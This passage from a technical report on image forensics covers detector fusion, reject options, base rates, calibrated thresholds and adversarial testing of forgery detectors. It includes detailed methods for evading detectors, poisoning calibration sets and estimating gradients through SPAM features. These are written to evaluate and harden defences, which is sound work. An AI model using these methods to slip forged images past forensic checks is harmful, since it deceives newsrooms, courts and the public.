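| 40% | 102 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 128 | 100% | 99.9% |

The filter works best against strong attacks, which networks handle worst. Attacks on the retrained network were harder to detect because they changed larger areas evenly, so a pixel's value could still be predicted well from its neighbours.

Schöttle and colleagues then passed every unflagged digit to the network. They report that the filter and the retrained network together were at least 96% accurate at every attack strength. They also claim that, for this network, the filter perfectly separates attacked from unattacked digits once the limit exceeds 31%, which contradicts their detection rate of 32.0% at a limit of 35%. For the combination to reach 96% accuracy at that limit, the retrained network would have to classify about 94% of the unflagged digits correctly.

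These results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on photographs. The digits are on a black background, where an attack can only brighten pixels, so nearly all the changes there raise the score. In a photograph, an attack brightens some pixels and darkens others, and these changes would largely cancel out because the formula as printed averages signed differences. Texture and sensor noise also make a photograph's pixels harder to predict, and a few unusual training images could raise the threshold considerably.

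The attacks also changed pixels far more than forensic attacks do. The filter flagged nothing when pixels could change by 13 grey levels, but fooling even the strongest of the SPAM-based detectors that Lorch and colleagues attacked on the resizing task took a typical change of less than half a level. SPAM features, which count patterns of differences instead of averaging them, would be better suited to changes that small. Schöttle and colleagues present their filter only as a proof of concept and leave more sensitive methods to future work.

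### When "authentic" and "tampered" are both right

An analyst who adds a trace detector has to decide what to do when it contradicts the original forensic tool. Fontani, Bonchi and colleagues (2014), in *Countering anti-forensics by means of data fusion*, point out that some contradictions are expected. If a forger splices in part of another picture and hides the traces, a splicing detector should find nothing, while a detector for the hiding method should respond.

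Their system combines the outputs using Dempster-Shafer theory, which *A Framework for Decision Fusion in Image Forensics Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Fontani, Bianchi and colleagues, 2013) had already applied to forensic tools. Each tool distributes a total weight of 1 among the possible conclusions and can leave part of it uncommitted. For example, a tool can assign 0.7 to "authentic" and leave the other 0.3 uncommitted rather than assign it to "manipulated".

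In a hypothetical case, the splicing tool gives "authentic" a weight of 0.7 and the trace detector gives "manipulated" a weight of 0.8. The simplest way to combine the results is to multiply the weights for each pair of outputs.

| | Trace detector: manipulated (0.8) | Trace detector: uncommitted (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing tool: authentic (0.7) | Contradiction, 0.56 | Authentic, 0.14 |
| Splicing tool: uncommitted (0.3) | Manipulated, 0.24 | Uncommitted, 0.06 |

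The standard rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives 0.55 for "manipulated", 0.32 for "authentic" and 0.14 uncommitted. These values are too weak a basis for a decision.

But when the splicing tool finds no trace of splicing, that doesn't establish that the image is authentic. If the trace detector also finds signs of hiding, the image is probably a forgery. The 0.56 then counts as evidence of manipulation, which raises the total to 0.80. The other 0.20 stays uncommitted, because neither tool has produced evidence that nobody hid anything.

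All of that 0.80 comes from the trace detector, so its false alarms become false alarms of the whole system. A detector of counter-forensic smoothing or noise could also respond to a photograph that someone smoothed or added grain to for innocent reasons. One safeguard is to reduce a tool's weight where it is known to be unreliable. *The Watchful Forensic Analyst* (2013) lists reliability values that depend on JPEG quality, from 0.65 for qualities just above 65 to 1.00 between 90 and 95, with a drop to 0.72 above 95. Multiplying the trace detector's 0.8 by a reliability of 0.65 would leave 0.52 for "manipulated" and 0.48 uncommitted.

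Fontani and colleagues tested their system on splicing in JPEG images, against a forger who used two counter-forensic methods. They report that fusion made these methods much less effective. But the test covered only one forensic task and used trace detectors for hiding methods that the analyst already knew about.

### When a detector should decline to answer

If much of the weight is uncommitted, the best output may be "cannot decide". A simple rule is to compare the harm of a wrong answer with the burden of an examination by a human expert. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the detector should refer to the expert every image for which its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%.

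The rule requires a reliable estimate of that chance. As the earlier likelihood example showed, an ordinary classifier doesn't provide one for unfamiliar images, so a detector with a reject option needs another measure of uncertainty.

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, compared several. They trained a ResNet50 network to distinguish photographs from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, then measured its uncertainty about each image in three ways:

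- Fisher information measures how strongly the image would affect the parameters of the network's final layers if the network learned from it.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of those layers, repeats the classification 20 times and measures how uncertain the results are.
- A Gaussian process reports more uncertainty the further an image's features lie from 1,000 reference points, half of them for each class.

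The Gaussian process uses the same exponential measure of similarity as the one-class support vector machine, so it also forms a kind of closed region, but around both generated images and photographs. A combined score is a weighted sum of all the measures, with weights chosen by a search procedure. The system rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold set on Stable Diffusion images and the matching photographs.

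The table shows the share of unattacked images that two of these scores rejected.

| Images | Gaussian process | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 2.1% | 33.9% |
| Midjourney | 47.8% | 90.6% |
| GLIDE | 38.7% | 88.8% |
| VQDM | 23.0% | 59.2% |
| BigGAN | 30.8% | 93.4% |
| StyleGAN3 faces | 12.6% | 29.1% |

In Yumlembam and colleagues' figures, the combined score rejects about a third of the correct decisions about photographs, although they write that it keeps nearly all of them. The network made 33 errors on the 16,000 test images from the first two rows. The combined score rejected all 33, along with about 5,300 images that the network had classified correctly.

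Across the five unfamiliar generators, the combined score rejected an average of 70% of the images that the network had mistaken for photographs. But it was no better at picking out the network's errors. It rejected 87% of the misclassified Midjourney images and 97% of the correctly classified ones. The score seems to respond to unfamiliar images in general, much as a one-class detector does.

### Rejecting attacked images

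Yumlembam and colleagues also attacked the network with full knowledge of it, using the one-step fast gradient sign method and ten steps of projected gradient descent. Because they set the limits on rescaled pixel values, the largest changes correspond to only about 0.6 to 2.9 grey levels. The strongest version made the network classify all 8,000 generated images as photographs. When applied to the real photographs, it made the network misclassify 1,508 of them.

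| Attack and largest change | Errors rejected, Gaussian process | Correct decisions rejected, Gaussian process | Errors rejected, combined | Correct decisions rejected, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 0.6 levels | 50.8% | 5.2% | 42.9% | 8.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, 2.9 levels | 65.1% | 8.7% | 50.7% | 8.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 0.6 levels | 99.7% | 30.0% | 74.7% | 6.3% |
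| Projected gradient descent, 2.9 levels | 100% | 22.0% | 74.0% | 8.8% |
| Average of all six tests | 80.5% | 15.8% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

As with the filter for digits, the attack that was better at fooling the network was easier to detect. Projected gradient descent probably moved the images' features far from all the reference points, where the Gaussian process's uncertainty is highest. The combined score did worse than this component alone, perhaps because the search for its weights used no attacked images.

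Even a 74% rejection rate lets many forgeries through. In the strongest attack, the network made 9,508 errors, and the combined score did not reject about 2,470 of them. Between 12% and 31% of the generated images passed as authentic, depending on how many of the remaining errors were misclassified photographs.

The combined score rejected 33% of the network's correct decisions without an attack, but fewer than 9% under attack. The study doesn't explain why. The attacks may have made the network more certain about photographs, or the threshold or scaling may have changed between the tests. Without an explanation, the results don't justify expecting the system to catch 61% of successful attacks while rejecting only 8% of correct decisions in ordinary use.

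A reject option also helps an attacker who wants to discredit a genuine photograph. The attacker no longer has to make the detector classify it as manipulated, because an output of "cannot decide" may be enough to keep a newspaper from printing it.

### An attacker who hides from both detectors

Barni, Stamm and Tondi point out in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* that defences of this kind rely on the assumption that the attacker will keep attacking the original detector. The forger in the digit example repaired only the first digits. Schöttle and colleagues attacked the network and ignored the filter, and Yumlembam and colleagues attacked the classifier but not the uncertainty scores. Retraining a detector on attacked images relies on the same assumption, because the training examples come from attacks on the old version.

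An attacker who knows about the added detector can look for a change that maximises

error of the classifier − λ × score of the added detector,

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Both the digit filter and the Gaussian process have scores with a slope to follow, so neither presents an obvious obstacle to this search. The results for the retrained network even suggest what a successful attack on the filter would look like. Those attacks happened to change large areas evenly, and with changes of up to 77 grey levels the filter flagged fewer than 5% of them. The joint attack by Warren He and colleagues on three detectors of adversarial images shows that such a search can succeed.

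The added detector is most useful when hiding one trace makes another stronger. Barni and colleagues describe a game-theoretic analysis of forgers who add or delete part of a video. The forger chooses how thoroughly to hide the edit, while the analyst sets one threshold for traces of editing and another for traces of hiding. Hiding the edit more thoroughly leaves less evidence of the edit but more evidence of the hiding, so the forger has to compromise. The forger can avoid this trade-off by finding a change that weakens both kinds of evidence at once.

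## Setting the threshold between missed detections and false alarms

Every detector described so far needs a threshold, and the best one depends on how people use the result. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) argues that wrongly certifying a fabricated image as authentic harms newsrooms and courts more than leaving an image unlabeled. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, is more concerned about false alarms. Anyone confronted with damaging evidence can claim that a machine generated it, and a detector that wrongly flags the image supports that claim.

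These costs determine the threshold in the likelihood ratio test from the beginning of the report. If a share π of all images is manipulated, a missed detection costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, the total cost is lowest when the detector flags an image whenever

P(I | H1) / P(I | H0) > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π.

Suppose that 1% of the images reaching a newsroom are manipulated, and that the editor considers missing one 20 times as bad as checking an authentic image unnecessarily. The threshold is then 99/20, or about 5. An expert examining a single disputed exhibit might start from a 50% chance of manipulation and consider a false accusation 100 times as bad as a missed forgery, which gives a threshold of 100.

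Giving both error rates equal weight means using a threshold of 1, which suits neither the newsroom nor the expert. It would be right for the newsroom only if a missed fake were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and for the expert only if the two errors were equally bad. Many papers use the equal error rate, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) defines as the operating point where the two error rates are the same. That choice ignores how bad each error is and what share of the images are manipulated.

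### How many flags are right

The share of manipulated images among all the images examined, called the base rate, strongly affects how far anyone can trust a flag. If the detector catches a share d of manipulated images and flags a share f of authentic ones, the share of its flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are manipulated.

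| | 1% false alarms, 5% missed | Same threshold under attack, 60% missed | Stricter threshold, 0.1% false alarms, 15% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images flagged | 950 | 400 | 850 |
| Authentic images flagged | 990 | 990 | 99 |
| All flags | 1,940 | 1,390 | 949 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 29% | 90% |
| Manipulated images missed | 50 | 600 | 150 |

At the first threshold, half of the flagged images are authentic even though the detector flags only 1% of authentic images, because there are 99 times as many authentic images as manipulated ones. The stricter threshold avoids 891 false alarms but misses 100 more fakes, so it is the better choice if a missed fake does less harm than about nine false alarms. The editor in the example, who considers a missed fake as harmful as 20 false alarms, should keep the looser threshold, as long as the staff can check 1,940 images.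 *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score good enough for choosing which images to review can be far too weak to support a public accusation.

The expert's exhibit has a 50% chance of having been manipulated. At the first threshold, a flag raises that probability to 99%, and without a flag it falls to 5%. If the forger may have attacked the detector and 60% of such attacks succeed, a flag still raises the probability to 98%, but without one it falls only to 38%. An expert who suspects an attack should therefore give little weight to a clean result. Since nobody knows the true base rate for disputed exhibits, the expert can instead report only the ratio d/f, which for a flag is 95 without an attack and 40 with one, and leave the starting probability to the court.

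### Detection at a fixed false alarm rate

Published results often don't show how much a detector catches when false alarms have to be rare. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes accuracy and average precision as the field's main measures. Other papers use the AUC. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2026), the proposed detector averages an AUC of 0.881 across 34 generators, compared with 0.779 for the next best. If the scores of real and generated images followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.881 would catch about 26% of generated images at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 8% at 0.1%. Actual scores follow other curves, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

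von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, measured such figures directly. They ran 11 published detectors and their own variant of one of them, RIGID, on 10,000 images from a 2026 competition, without retraining any of them. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID with DINOv3 | 0.624 | 1.7% | 6.5% |
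| UnivFD | 0.600 | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 3.8% | 13.5% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 2.2% | 8.1% |

At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, random guessing would have detection rates of 1% and 5%. IAPL had the highest detection rate at both settings, although its AUC is close to that of random guessing, so a buyer who chose by AUC would have picked the wrong detector. Even with IAPL, only 38 of 1,028 flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

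Accuracy can mislead in the same way. Hashmi and colleagues found that the detector OmniAID was 93.25% accurate on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. When they moved its threshold so that at most 1% of the generated images passed as authentic, it accepted almost none of the real ones.

Multimodal language models, which can examine a picture and explain their verdict, did better on a different test set. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) reports that, at a 5% false alarm rate, Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 69.5% of generated images designed to look credible and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 55.3%, while most other models caught less than 30%. Watermark developers use a stricter standard, and *SynthID-Image* (2025) gives detection rates at 0.1% false alarms. But a watermark detector looks for a signal added by the generator, so it can't detect images from generators that don't add one.

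### What extra members cost

Under the AND rule of Lorch and colleagues, each member can cause a false alarm by itself. Three members that each flag 1% of authentic images therefore flag between 1% and 3% together, depending on how far their errors overlap. With independent errors, the total is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Zisman and Shaham (2026), in *RealStats*, use the general form of this calculation,

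1 − (1 − t)^K,

for K independent members that each flag a share t.

In the newsroom, a false-alarm rate of 2.97% means about 2,940 false alarms, compared with 990 for one member alone. Even if the extra members caught every manipulated image, only 25% of the flags would be right, down from 49%.

An analyst who can tolerate a total false alarm rate of 1% can allow each of the three members a third of that. The total can't exceed the sum of the members' rates, so it stays within 1% however their false alarms overlap. Knowing that the false alarms are independent would raise each member's share only from 0.333% to 0.334%. If a larger share would help the two-class detector catch many more forgeries but barely help the others, it is better to give that detector 0.6% and the others 0.2% each.

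Overlapping errors leave part of the false-alarm allowance unused. If each of three members flags 33 of 10,000 authentic images, but 20 of those 99 flags fall on images that another member has already flagged, the system flags only 79 images out of an allowed 100. Converting the members' scores to a common scale, keeping only the most suspicious score for each image, and setting one threshold on that score avoids this problem. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a particle physics paper, does this with scores from many regions of a measurement, so that the threshold accounts for their number and their correlations.

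A vote reduces false alarms instead. Ali ran three detectors on 2,000 older photographs from Flickr and 2,000 images from OpenAI's generator GPT-Image-2. The last column of the table is calculated from the measured rates, assuming a base rate of 1%.

| Flag an image if | Photographs flagged | Generated images caught | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SigLIP2 classifier flags it | 16.8% | 85.0% | 5% |
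| The SigLIP2 and DINOv2 ensemble flags it | 5.5% | 79.1% | 13% |
| Any of the three detectors flags it | 20.7% | 95.7% | 4% |
| At least two flag it | 1.7% | 69.5% | 30% |
| All three flag it | 0% | 6.5% | Unknown |

On this balanced test set, the any-of-three rule had the highest accuracy, at 87.5% compared with 83.9% for the two-of-three rule. At a base rate of 1%, however, it would give the newsroom more than 20,000 false alarms. If the detectors' errors were independent, at least two would have flagged the same photograph in 0.9% of cases. The observed rate was about twice that, so the detectors share some weaknesses.

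The third detector, Community Forensics, flagged one photograph and caught only 7.5% of the generated images. Its scores separated photographs from generated images, but at a much lower threshold than the default. A single detector at a stricter threshold might do as well as voting, but Ali did not compare the two. Voting also makes an attack easier, since the forger has to fool only two of the three detectors.

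### How many authentic images calibration takes

Default thresholds are unreliable. *REALIS* (2026) found that at the usual threshold of 0.5, the share of real images that detectors flagged ranged from under 1% to 59%. An analyst should instead calibrate the detector by setting the threshold from its scores on authentic images not used in training. The parameter ν of a one-class detector limits the false-alarm rate only on the training images.

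The number of images limits what anyone can claim. Barni and colleagues kept 997 authentic images for testing. A detector with a false alarm rate f flags none of n independent images with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and for n = 997 this falls to 5% when f is 0.3%. So a perfect record on 997 images still allows a rate of about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or nearly 300 false alarms among the newsroom's 99,000 authentic images. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of images. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a single false alarm. (Ali gives slightly higher limits, 1.83% for 200 images and 0.18% for 2,000, because he uses a two-sided interval.)

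The upper limit on the error rate assumes that the test images are independent. Lorch and colleagues tested on 25 patches from each of 100 photographs. No errors in 2,500 independent patches would put the limit at 0.12%, but if patches from the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that of 100 images, with a limit of 3%.

Setting a threshold requires a similar allowance for chance. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 authentic images, wants at most 1% false alarms, and places the threshold so that ten of the images score above it. The true false-alarm rate will then exceed 1% in about 58% of such attempts. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the analyst can leave at most four images above the threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, a general method of this kind by Tong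 and colleagues. The algorithm ranks the scores of held-out images from one class and chooses a threshold strict enough that the error rate for that class is very likely to stay within the analyst's limit.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration guarantees an average false alarm rate without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) applies it to a detector of generated chest X-rays, with 3,000 genuine X-rays for calibration. If sᵢ is the score of calibration image i and a higher score is more suspicious, a new image x with score s(x) gets the value

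p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is no greater than α, the chosen false alarm rate. With n = 3,000 and α = 1%, it flags an image if at most 29 of the calibration images score as high or higher.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If x is authentic and comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 3,001 places when all the images are ranked by score. Its chance of landing in the top 30 is therefore 30/3,001, or just under 1%. This argument is valid only if the images are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable, and the analyst fixed the scoring method without using the calibration images. It applies to any detector, including the combined ones.

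The smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration images. A detector calibrated this way on Barni and colleagues' 997 test images would never flag anything at that rate. A small set can also keep the actual false alarm rate below the permitted one. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025), which deals with AI-written text, tested sets of 30, 50 and 200 examples, and detection improved as the sets grew. With 30 examples and a limit of 5%, the detector can flag only what scores higher than all 30, which gives an average false alarm rate of 3.2%.

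*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, not necessarily for any particular one. With 1,000 images and α = 1%, about 46% of calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate above 1%. The typical deviation is 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.1 with 10,000. The stricter method of Tong and colleagues better suits an analyst who has to defend one particular threshold in court.

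A detector can meet its average false alarm rate and still exceed it for some groups of images. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of uncompressed photographs and 5.5% of compressed ones, its overall rate is 1% when one photograph in ten is compressed. The particle physics paper on localized anomalies avoids this problem by ranking each measurement only against calibration data from the same energy range. A forensic analyst could similarly group images by camera model or JPEG quality, but each group would need its own 999 calibration images for a rate of 0.1%.

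A p-value of 0.01 also doesn't mean that the image has a 1% chance of being authentic, because that chance depends on the base rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing detection, notes that calibration sets the operating point but doesn't improve the ranking of the scores. Even with perfect calibration, IAPL would catch only 3.8% of the competition's generated images at a 1% false alarm rate.

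For screening many images at once, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) advises against applying the same unadjusted threshold to each p-value. A newsroom can instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of flags that are wrong. It sorts all m images by p-value, smallest first, and flags the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and q is the tolerated share of wrong flags. In the base-rate example, the stricter threshold flagged 949 of 100,000 images. With q = 11%, the limit for the 949th p-value is 0.00104, so the procedure would flag all of them. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) explains that the procedure remains valid even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. However, it needs many calibration images when fakes are very rare. To flag only ten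 images out of 100,000 at the same q, the newsroom would need about 91,000 authentic images for calibration.

### New cameras, phones and compression

The guarantee fails if incoming authentic images differ from the calibration images. Zisman and Shaham tested this with a detector calibrated entirely on real images, with only about 1,000 faces among its reference images. They gave it 30,000 real faces from another, mostly higher-resolution collection. The p-values of these faces were no longer evenly spread between 0 and 1, so a 1% threshold no longer meant 1% false alarms. The detector still ranked generated faces as more suspicious than real ones in 79% of pairs. A detector can therefore keep an acceptable AUC while its false alarm rate moves away from the chosen level.

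von Stryk and Keuper report the most striking change. UnivFD flagged 0.2% of 9,115 smartphone photographs with a threshold set on images from an older generator, and 39.1% of the same photographs with a threshold set on the 2026 competition images. Part of this contrast comes from their use of the equal error rate. A detector with an AUC of 0.6 has an equal error rate of about 43% if its scores follow normal curves, so the second threshold already tolerated roughly that many false alarms on the competition's own photographs. The effect of the phone photographs is clearer for Effort. Its equal error rate on the competition images should be close to 50%, but it flagged 91.3% of the phone photographs.

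Von Stryk and Keuper found that only two of the 12 detectors produced more false alarms on photographs from newer phone models, even though phones now merge several exposures and remove noise with neural networks. Four produced fewer, and the other six showed no clear difference. But only 212 of the roughly 676,000 photographs with a known phone release date came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the results provide little evidence about current models. Light also affected some detectors. AIDE's false alarm rate was 24.6 percentage points higher in very dim scenes.

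Compression can also shift the rate, as the JPEG results of Barni and colleagues suggested. An analyst should therefore compress and resize the calibration images in the same way as the images under examination.

If a detector's only problem is a misplaced threshold, moving the threshold fixes it. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) attributes many errors to changes in the share of fakes and in the generators that made them, and corrects for both by adding a constant to the detector's raw output. Adding a constant can't fix a detector that ranks the images badly, as five of the 12 detectors in *LAION-Mobile* did, with AUCs clearly below 0.5.

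The p-values can reveal a mismatch between the calibration images and incoming images. Among authentic images like those used for calibration, about 10% should have a p-value of 0.1 or less. If a newsroom receives 10,000 images and 1% are manipulated, it should see at most about 1,090 such values. If it sees 1,800, the calibration images no longer represent the incoming ones. *WATCH* (2025) develops this idea into a method for monitoring AI systems after deployment.

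### What the guarantee covers under attack

The false alarm guarantee covers only authentic images, so it still holds when someone attacks a manipulated image. But it doesn't limit missed detections, which rose from 50 to 600 in the base-rate example while the false alarm rate stayed the same. The guarantee fails if someone alters an authentic photograph to discredit it, because the altered photograph no longer resembles the calibration images. It also fails if someone slips forgeries into the calibration set. With 3,000 calibration images and α = 1%, 30 planted images with very high scores would stop the detector from flagging any image that scores lower than they do.

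Limiting missed detections requires calibrating the threshold on manipulated images, and Hashmi and colleagues also calibrate on attacked ones. Their method estimates the input from which a generator could have produced an image, then regenerates the image from that input. A worse copy gives a higher authenticity score. The system certifies an image as authentic only if every generator it covers copies the image poorly, and otherwise gives no verdict.

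They place the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of generated images, so about 1% of these images pass as authentic. They call this the false positive rate, but this report calls it the missed detection rate. They then attack the same calibration images, changing each pixel by up to eight grey levels to raise the score, and set a second threshold at the 99th percentile of the attacked scores. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the attack raised the threshold only from 0.0365 to 0.038.

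The second limit holds only for attacks like the one used in calibration. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that a better search or a new kind of attack could exceed it, and the defender would then have to calibrate again. Their attack also only approximated the copying process, so an attack with a more exact approximation might achieve higher scores. The threshold may also be based on only the 200 Stable Diffusion 3 images in the calibration collection. If so, only two images lie above it, and the true missed detection rate could be as high as 3% even without a stronger attack.

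Because the limit on missed detections is strict, the system can certify few images. Of 3,000 pictures collected from Reddit, 37.2% exceeded the threshold for a 2022 generator, but at most 2.6% did so for any of the 2024 generators.

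## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A test of a detector's resistance to attack is only as reliable as the attack it uses. Hashmi and colleagues could limit missed detections only for attacks like their own, and the distortion figures for the combined detectors have the same weakness. A poor search fails to find adversarial images that a better one would, so the detector looks safer than it is. A serious test therefore assumes that the attacker knows the detector perfectly, and the evaluator also has to check that the attack uses that knowledge well.

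### The test in order

The steps below mostly follow the experiments of Lorch and colleagues.

1. Fix the detector and its threshold before the attack. The threshold should come from authentic images, and nobody should move it after seeing attacked ones. Two detectors under comparison need the same false alarm rate, since a stricter threshold alone makes a detector harder to fool.
2. Choose manipulated images that the detector recognises before the attack, and use the same ones against every detector.
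3. Attack the final decision of the whole system, including the combiner, any added detector and any processing of the image beforehand.
4. Keep the pixels whole-numbered between 0 and 255, and score the image after saving and reopening it.
5. Repeat the attack with wider safety margins.
6. Report the success rate, the distortion and each member's decision at every margin.

The smooth AND rule that makes the final decision can be hard to attack directly. It multiplies three values between 0 and 1, and the slope of the product is almost zero when a score is far below its threshold. With a steepness of 5 and a score 10 units too low, the slope is about 10⁻²¹, too small to guide a search. Lorch and colleagues therefore attacked the logarithm of the product, whose slope at the same point is about 5. The two versions accept exactly the same images, but an evaluator who attacked the original product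 might have concluded that the rule was unbreakable.

Rounding pixel values can undo an attack and so make a weak detector look strong. Carlini and Farid found that rounding undid attacks with generated images, and Tondi (2018), in *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, found the same with attacks on manipulation detectors. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, avoided the problem by changing pixels by exactly one level, the smallest change that survives rounding. Lorch and colleagues rounded at the end of every iteration so that the next iteration could make up for whatever the rounding undid.

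The wider margins represent an attacker who expects recompression or has only a surrogate detector. According to Gragnaniello and colleagues, an attacker can try to restore the features of the authentic original or aim for the nearest point across the detector's boundary. The nearest point is quicker to reach, but the attack is more likely to fail against a different detector. A test at margin 0 covers only an attacker who aims for the nearest point.

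Success rate and distortion should be reported together because either can mislead alone. For example, an attack might fool detector A on all 100 images with an average distortion of 0.30, but fool detector B on only the 60 easiest images, with an average of 0.25. B would look weaker by distortion alone, although it resisted 40 attacks. Lorch and colleagues also averaged over successful attacks only, but this matters little in their case because at least 97% succeeded. Taking the median over all images, and counting each failure as infinite distortion, avoids the problem as long as more than half of the attacks succeed.

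The members' decisions help explain the result. For example, the original combiner accepted images that its members had classified as manipulated.

A detector can also pass a small test by luck. If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb given earlier, and that limit applies only to the attack tested.

### Why SPAM features hide the slope

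Most attacks calculate how a very slight change to each pixel would affect the detector's score, then change the pixels in the direction that helps the attacker most. This calculation doesn't work on SPAM features because they are counts, which usually all stay the same when a pixel changes very slightly.

The version that Lorch and colleagues use shows the problem. For four neighbouring pixels a, b, c and d, the filter computes

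r = a − 3b + 3c − d.

The result, r, is divided by 4.5, rounded, and limited to −1, 0 or 1. For the pixels 60, 62, 61 and 61, r is −4, and −4/4.5 is −0.89, which rounds to −1. Raising the third pixel to 61.1 changes r to −3.7, which still rounds to −1 after division. The measured slope is therefore zero, which gives an ordinary attack no information. Raising the same pixel by a whole step, to 62, changes r to −1, which rounds to 0 after division and so changes the counts.

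*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* adds that the attacker has to keep pixel values as whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent doesn't do. Neither obstacle protects the detector. An attacker can estimate the gradient by other means, so a detector that lacks one would wrongly appear secure in a test that uses only off-the-shelf gradient attacks.

### Finite differences

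Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2017), in *A Gradient-Based Pixel-Domain Attack against SVM Detection of Global Image Manipulations*, dealt with both obstacles by changing pixel values in whole steps. Their attack raises one pixel by 1, recomputes the features and the score, records the difference, restores the pixel and moves on to the next. In the example above, it would register the jump from −1 to 0 that the ordinary slope doesn't capture. Barni and colleagues later used this attack on the one-and-a-half-class classifier.

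The attack then ranks the pixels by the size of their effect and changes as few of the top-ranked ones as it can. If changing the largest permitted share of pixels isn't enough, it starts another round.

The method needs only the detector's score, not its internal workings, but it is slow. Estimating the slope once for a patch of 512 × 512 pixels takes 262,144 evaluations of the score, one per pixel. Storing intermediate results speeds this up, because each pixel affects only a few of the counts. Chen and colleagues also introduced a faster way to estimate the slope. Their attack succeeded in every case against detectors of median filtering and two kinds of contrast adjustment, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 to 70 dB, equivalent to a mean squared error between 0.65 and 0.0065. The attack also worked when the attacker had trained a surrogate on different images.

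The original attack could change up to 20% of the pixels in each round. Lorch and colleagues found that smaller shares gave lower distortion, because neighbouring pixels affect the same counts and the first estimates soon go out of date. At a share of 0.1%, however, the attack needed an average of 29 rounds at margin 0 and 61 at the widest margin, and it sometimes got stuck before fooling the detector. They used 5% for their comparison, which kept the success rate above 95%.

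### A differentiable substitute

Lorch and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the counts only to calculate the slope. The detector's score still comes from the exact SPAM features, so an attack can't count as successful by fooling only the approximation.

The approximation builds on earlier work by Cozzolino and colleagues, who had rebuilt SPAM extraction as a small neural network. The network compares each group of four filtered values with 81 templates, one for every possible combination of −1, 0 and 1, and adds one to the count of the best match. The smooth version divides that one count among all the templates, giving template t the share

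exp(α mₜ) / Σ exp(α mᵢ),

where mₜ is higher the closer the match, and α controls how strongly the best match dominates.

A simplified case with one filtered value and three templates, at −4.5, 0 and 4.5, shows the effect. Here mₜ is minus the distance to the template, and α is 0.3.

| Third pixel | Filtered value | Exact count goes to | Share for −4.5 | Share for 0 | Share for 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
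| 61 | −4 | −4.5 | 69% | 24% | 6% |
| 61.1 | −3.7 | −4.5 | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| 62 | −1 | 0 | 27% | 58% | 15% |

The change of 0.1 leaves the exact count the same but shifts the shares in the direction that eventually changes the count. A higher α makes the shares approximate the real counts more closely but flattens the slope again, so getting a usable slope means accepting a rougher approximation. Lorch and colleagues tried a range of values and got the lowest distortion at α = 0.3.

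They combined this slope with an existing search method, DDN (decoupling direction and norm). Each iteration takes a step that raises the score, then scales the total change to a set size. If the image now fools the detector, that size shrinks by 0.5%; otherwise it grows by 0.5%. The search runs for 1,000 iterations, so it keeps looking for a smaller change after its first success.

### What the better attack found

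The table compares the two attacks on the original one-and-a-half-class classifier for the resizing task. Distortion is again the root mean squared error. The last column gives the corresponding excess for the two-class detector alone.

| Margin | Finite differences | Differentiable substitute | Excess of finite differences | Excess on the two-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 9% | 7% |
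| 1 | 0.261 | 0.236 | 11% | 18% |
| 25 | 0.306 | 0.268 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.333 | 0.285 | 17% | 25% |
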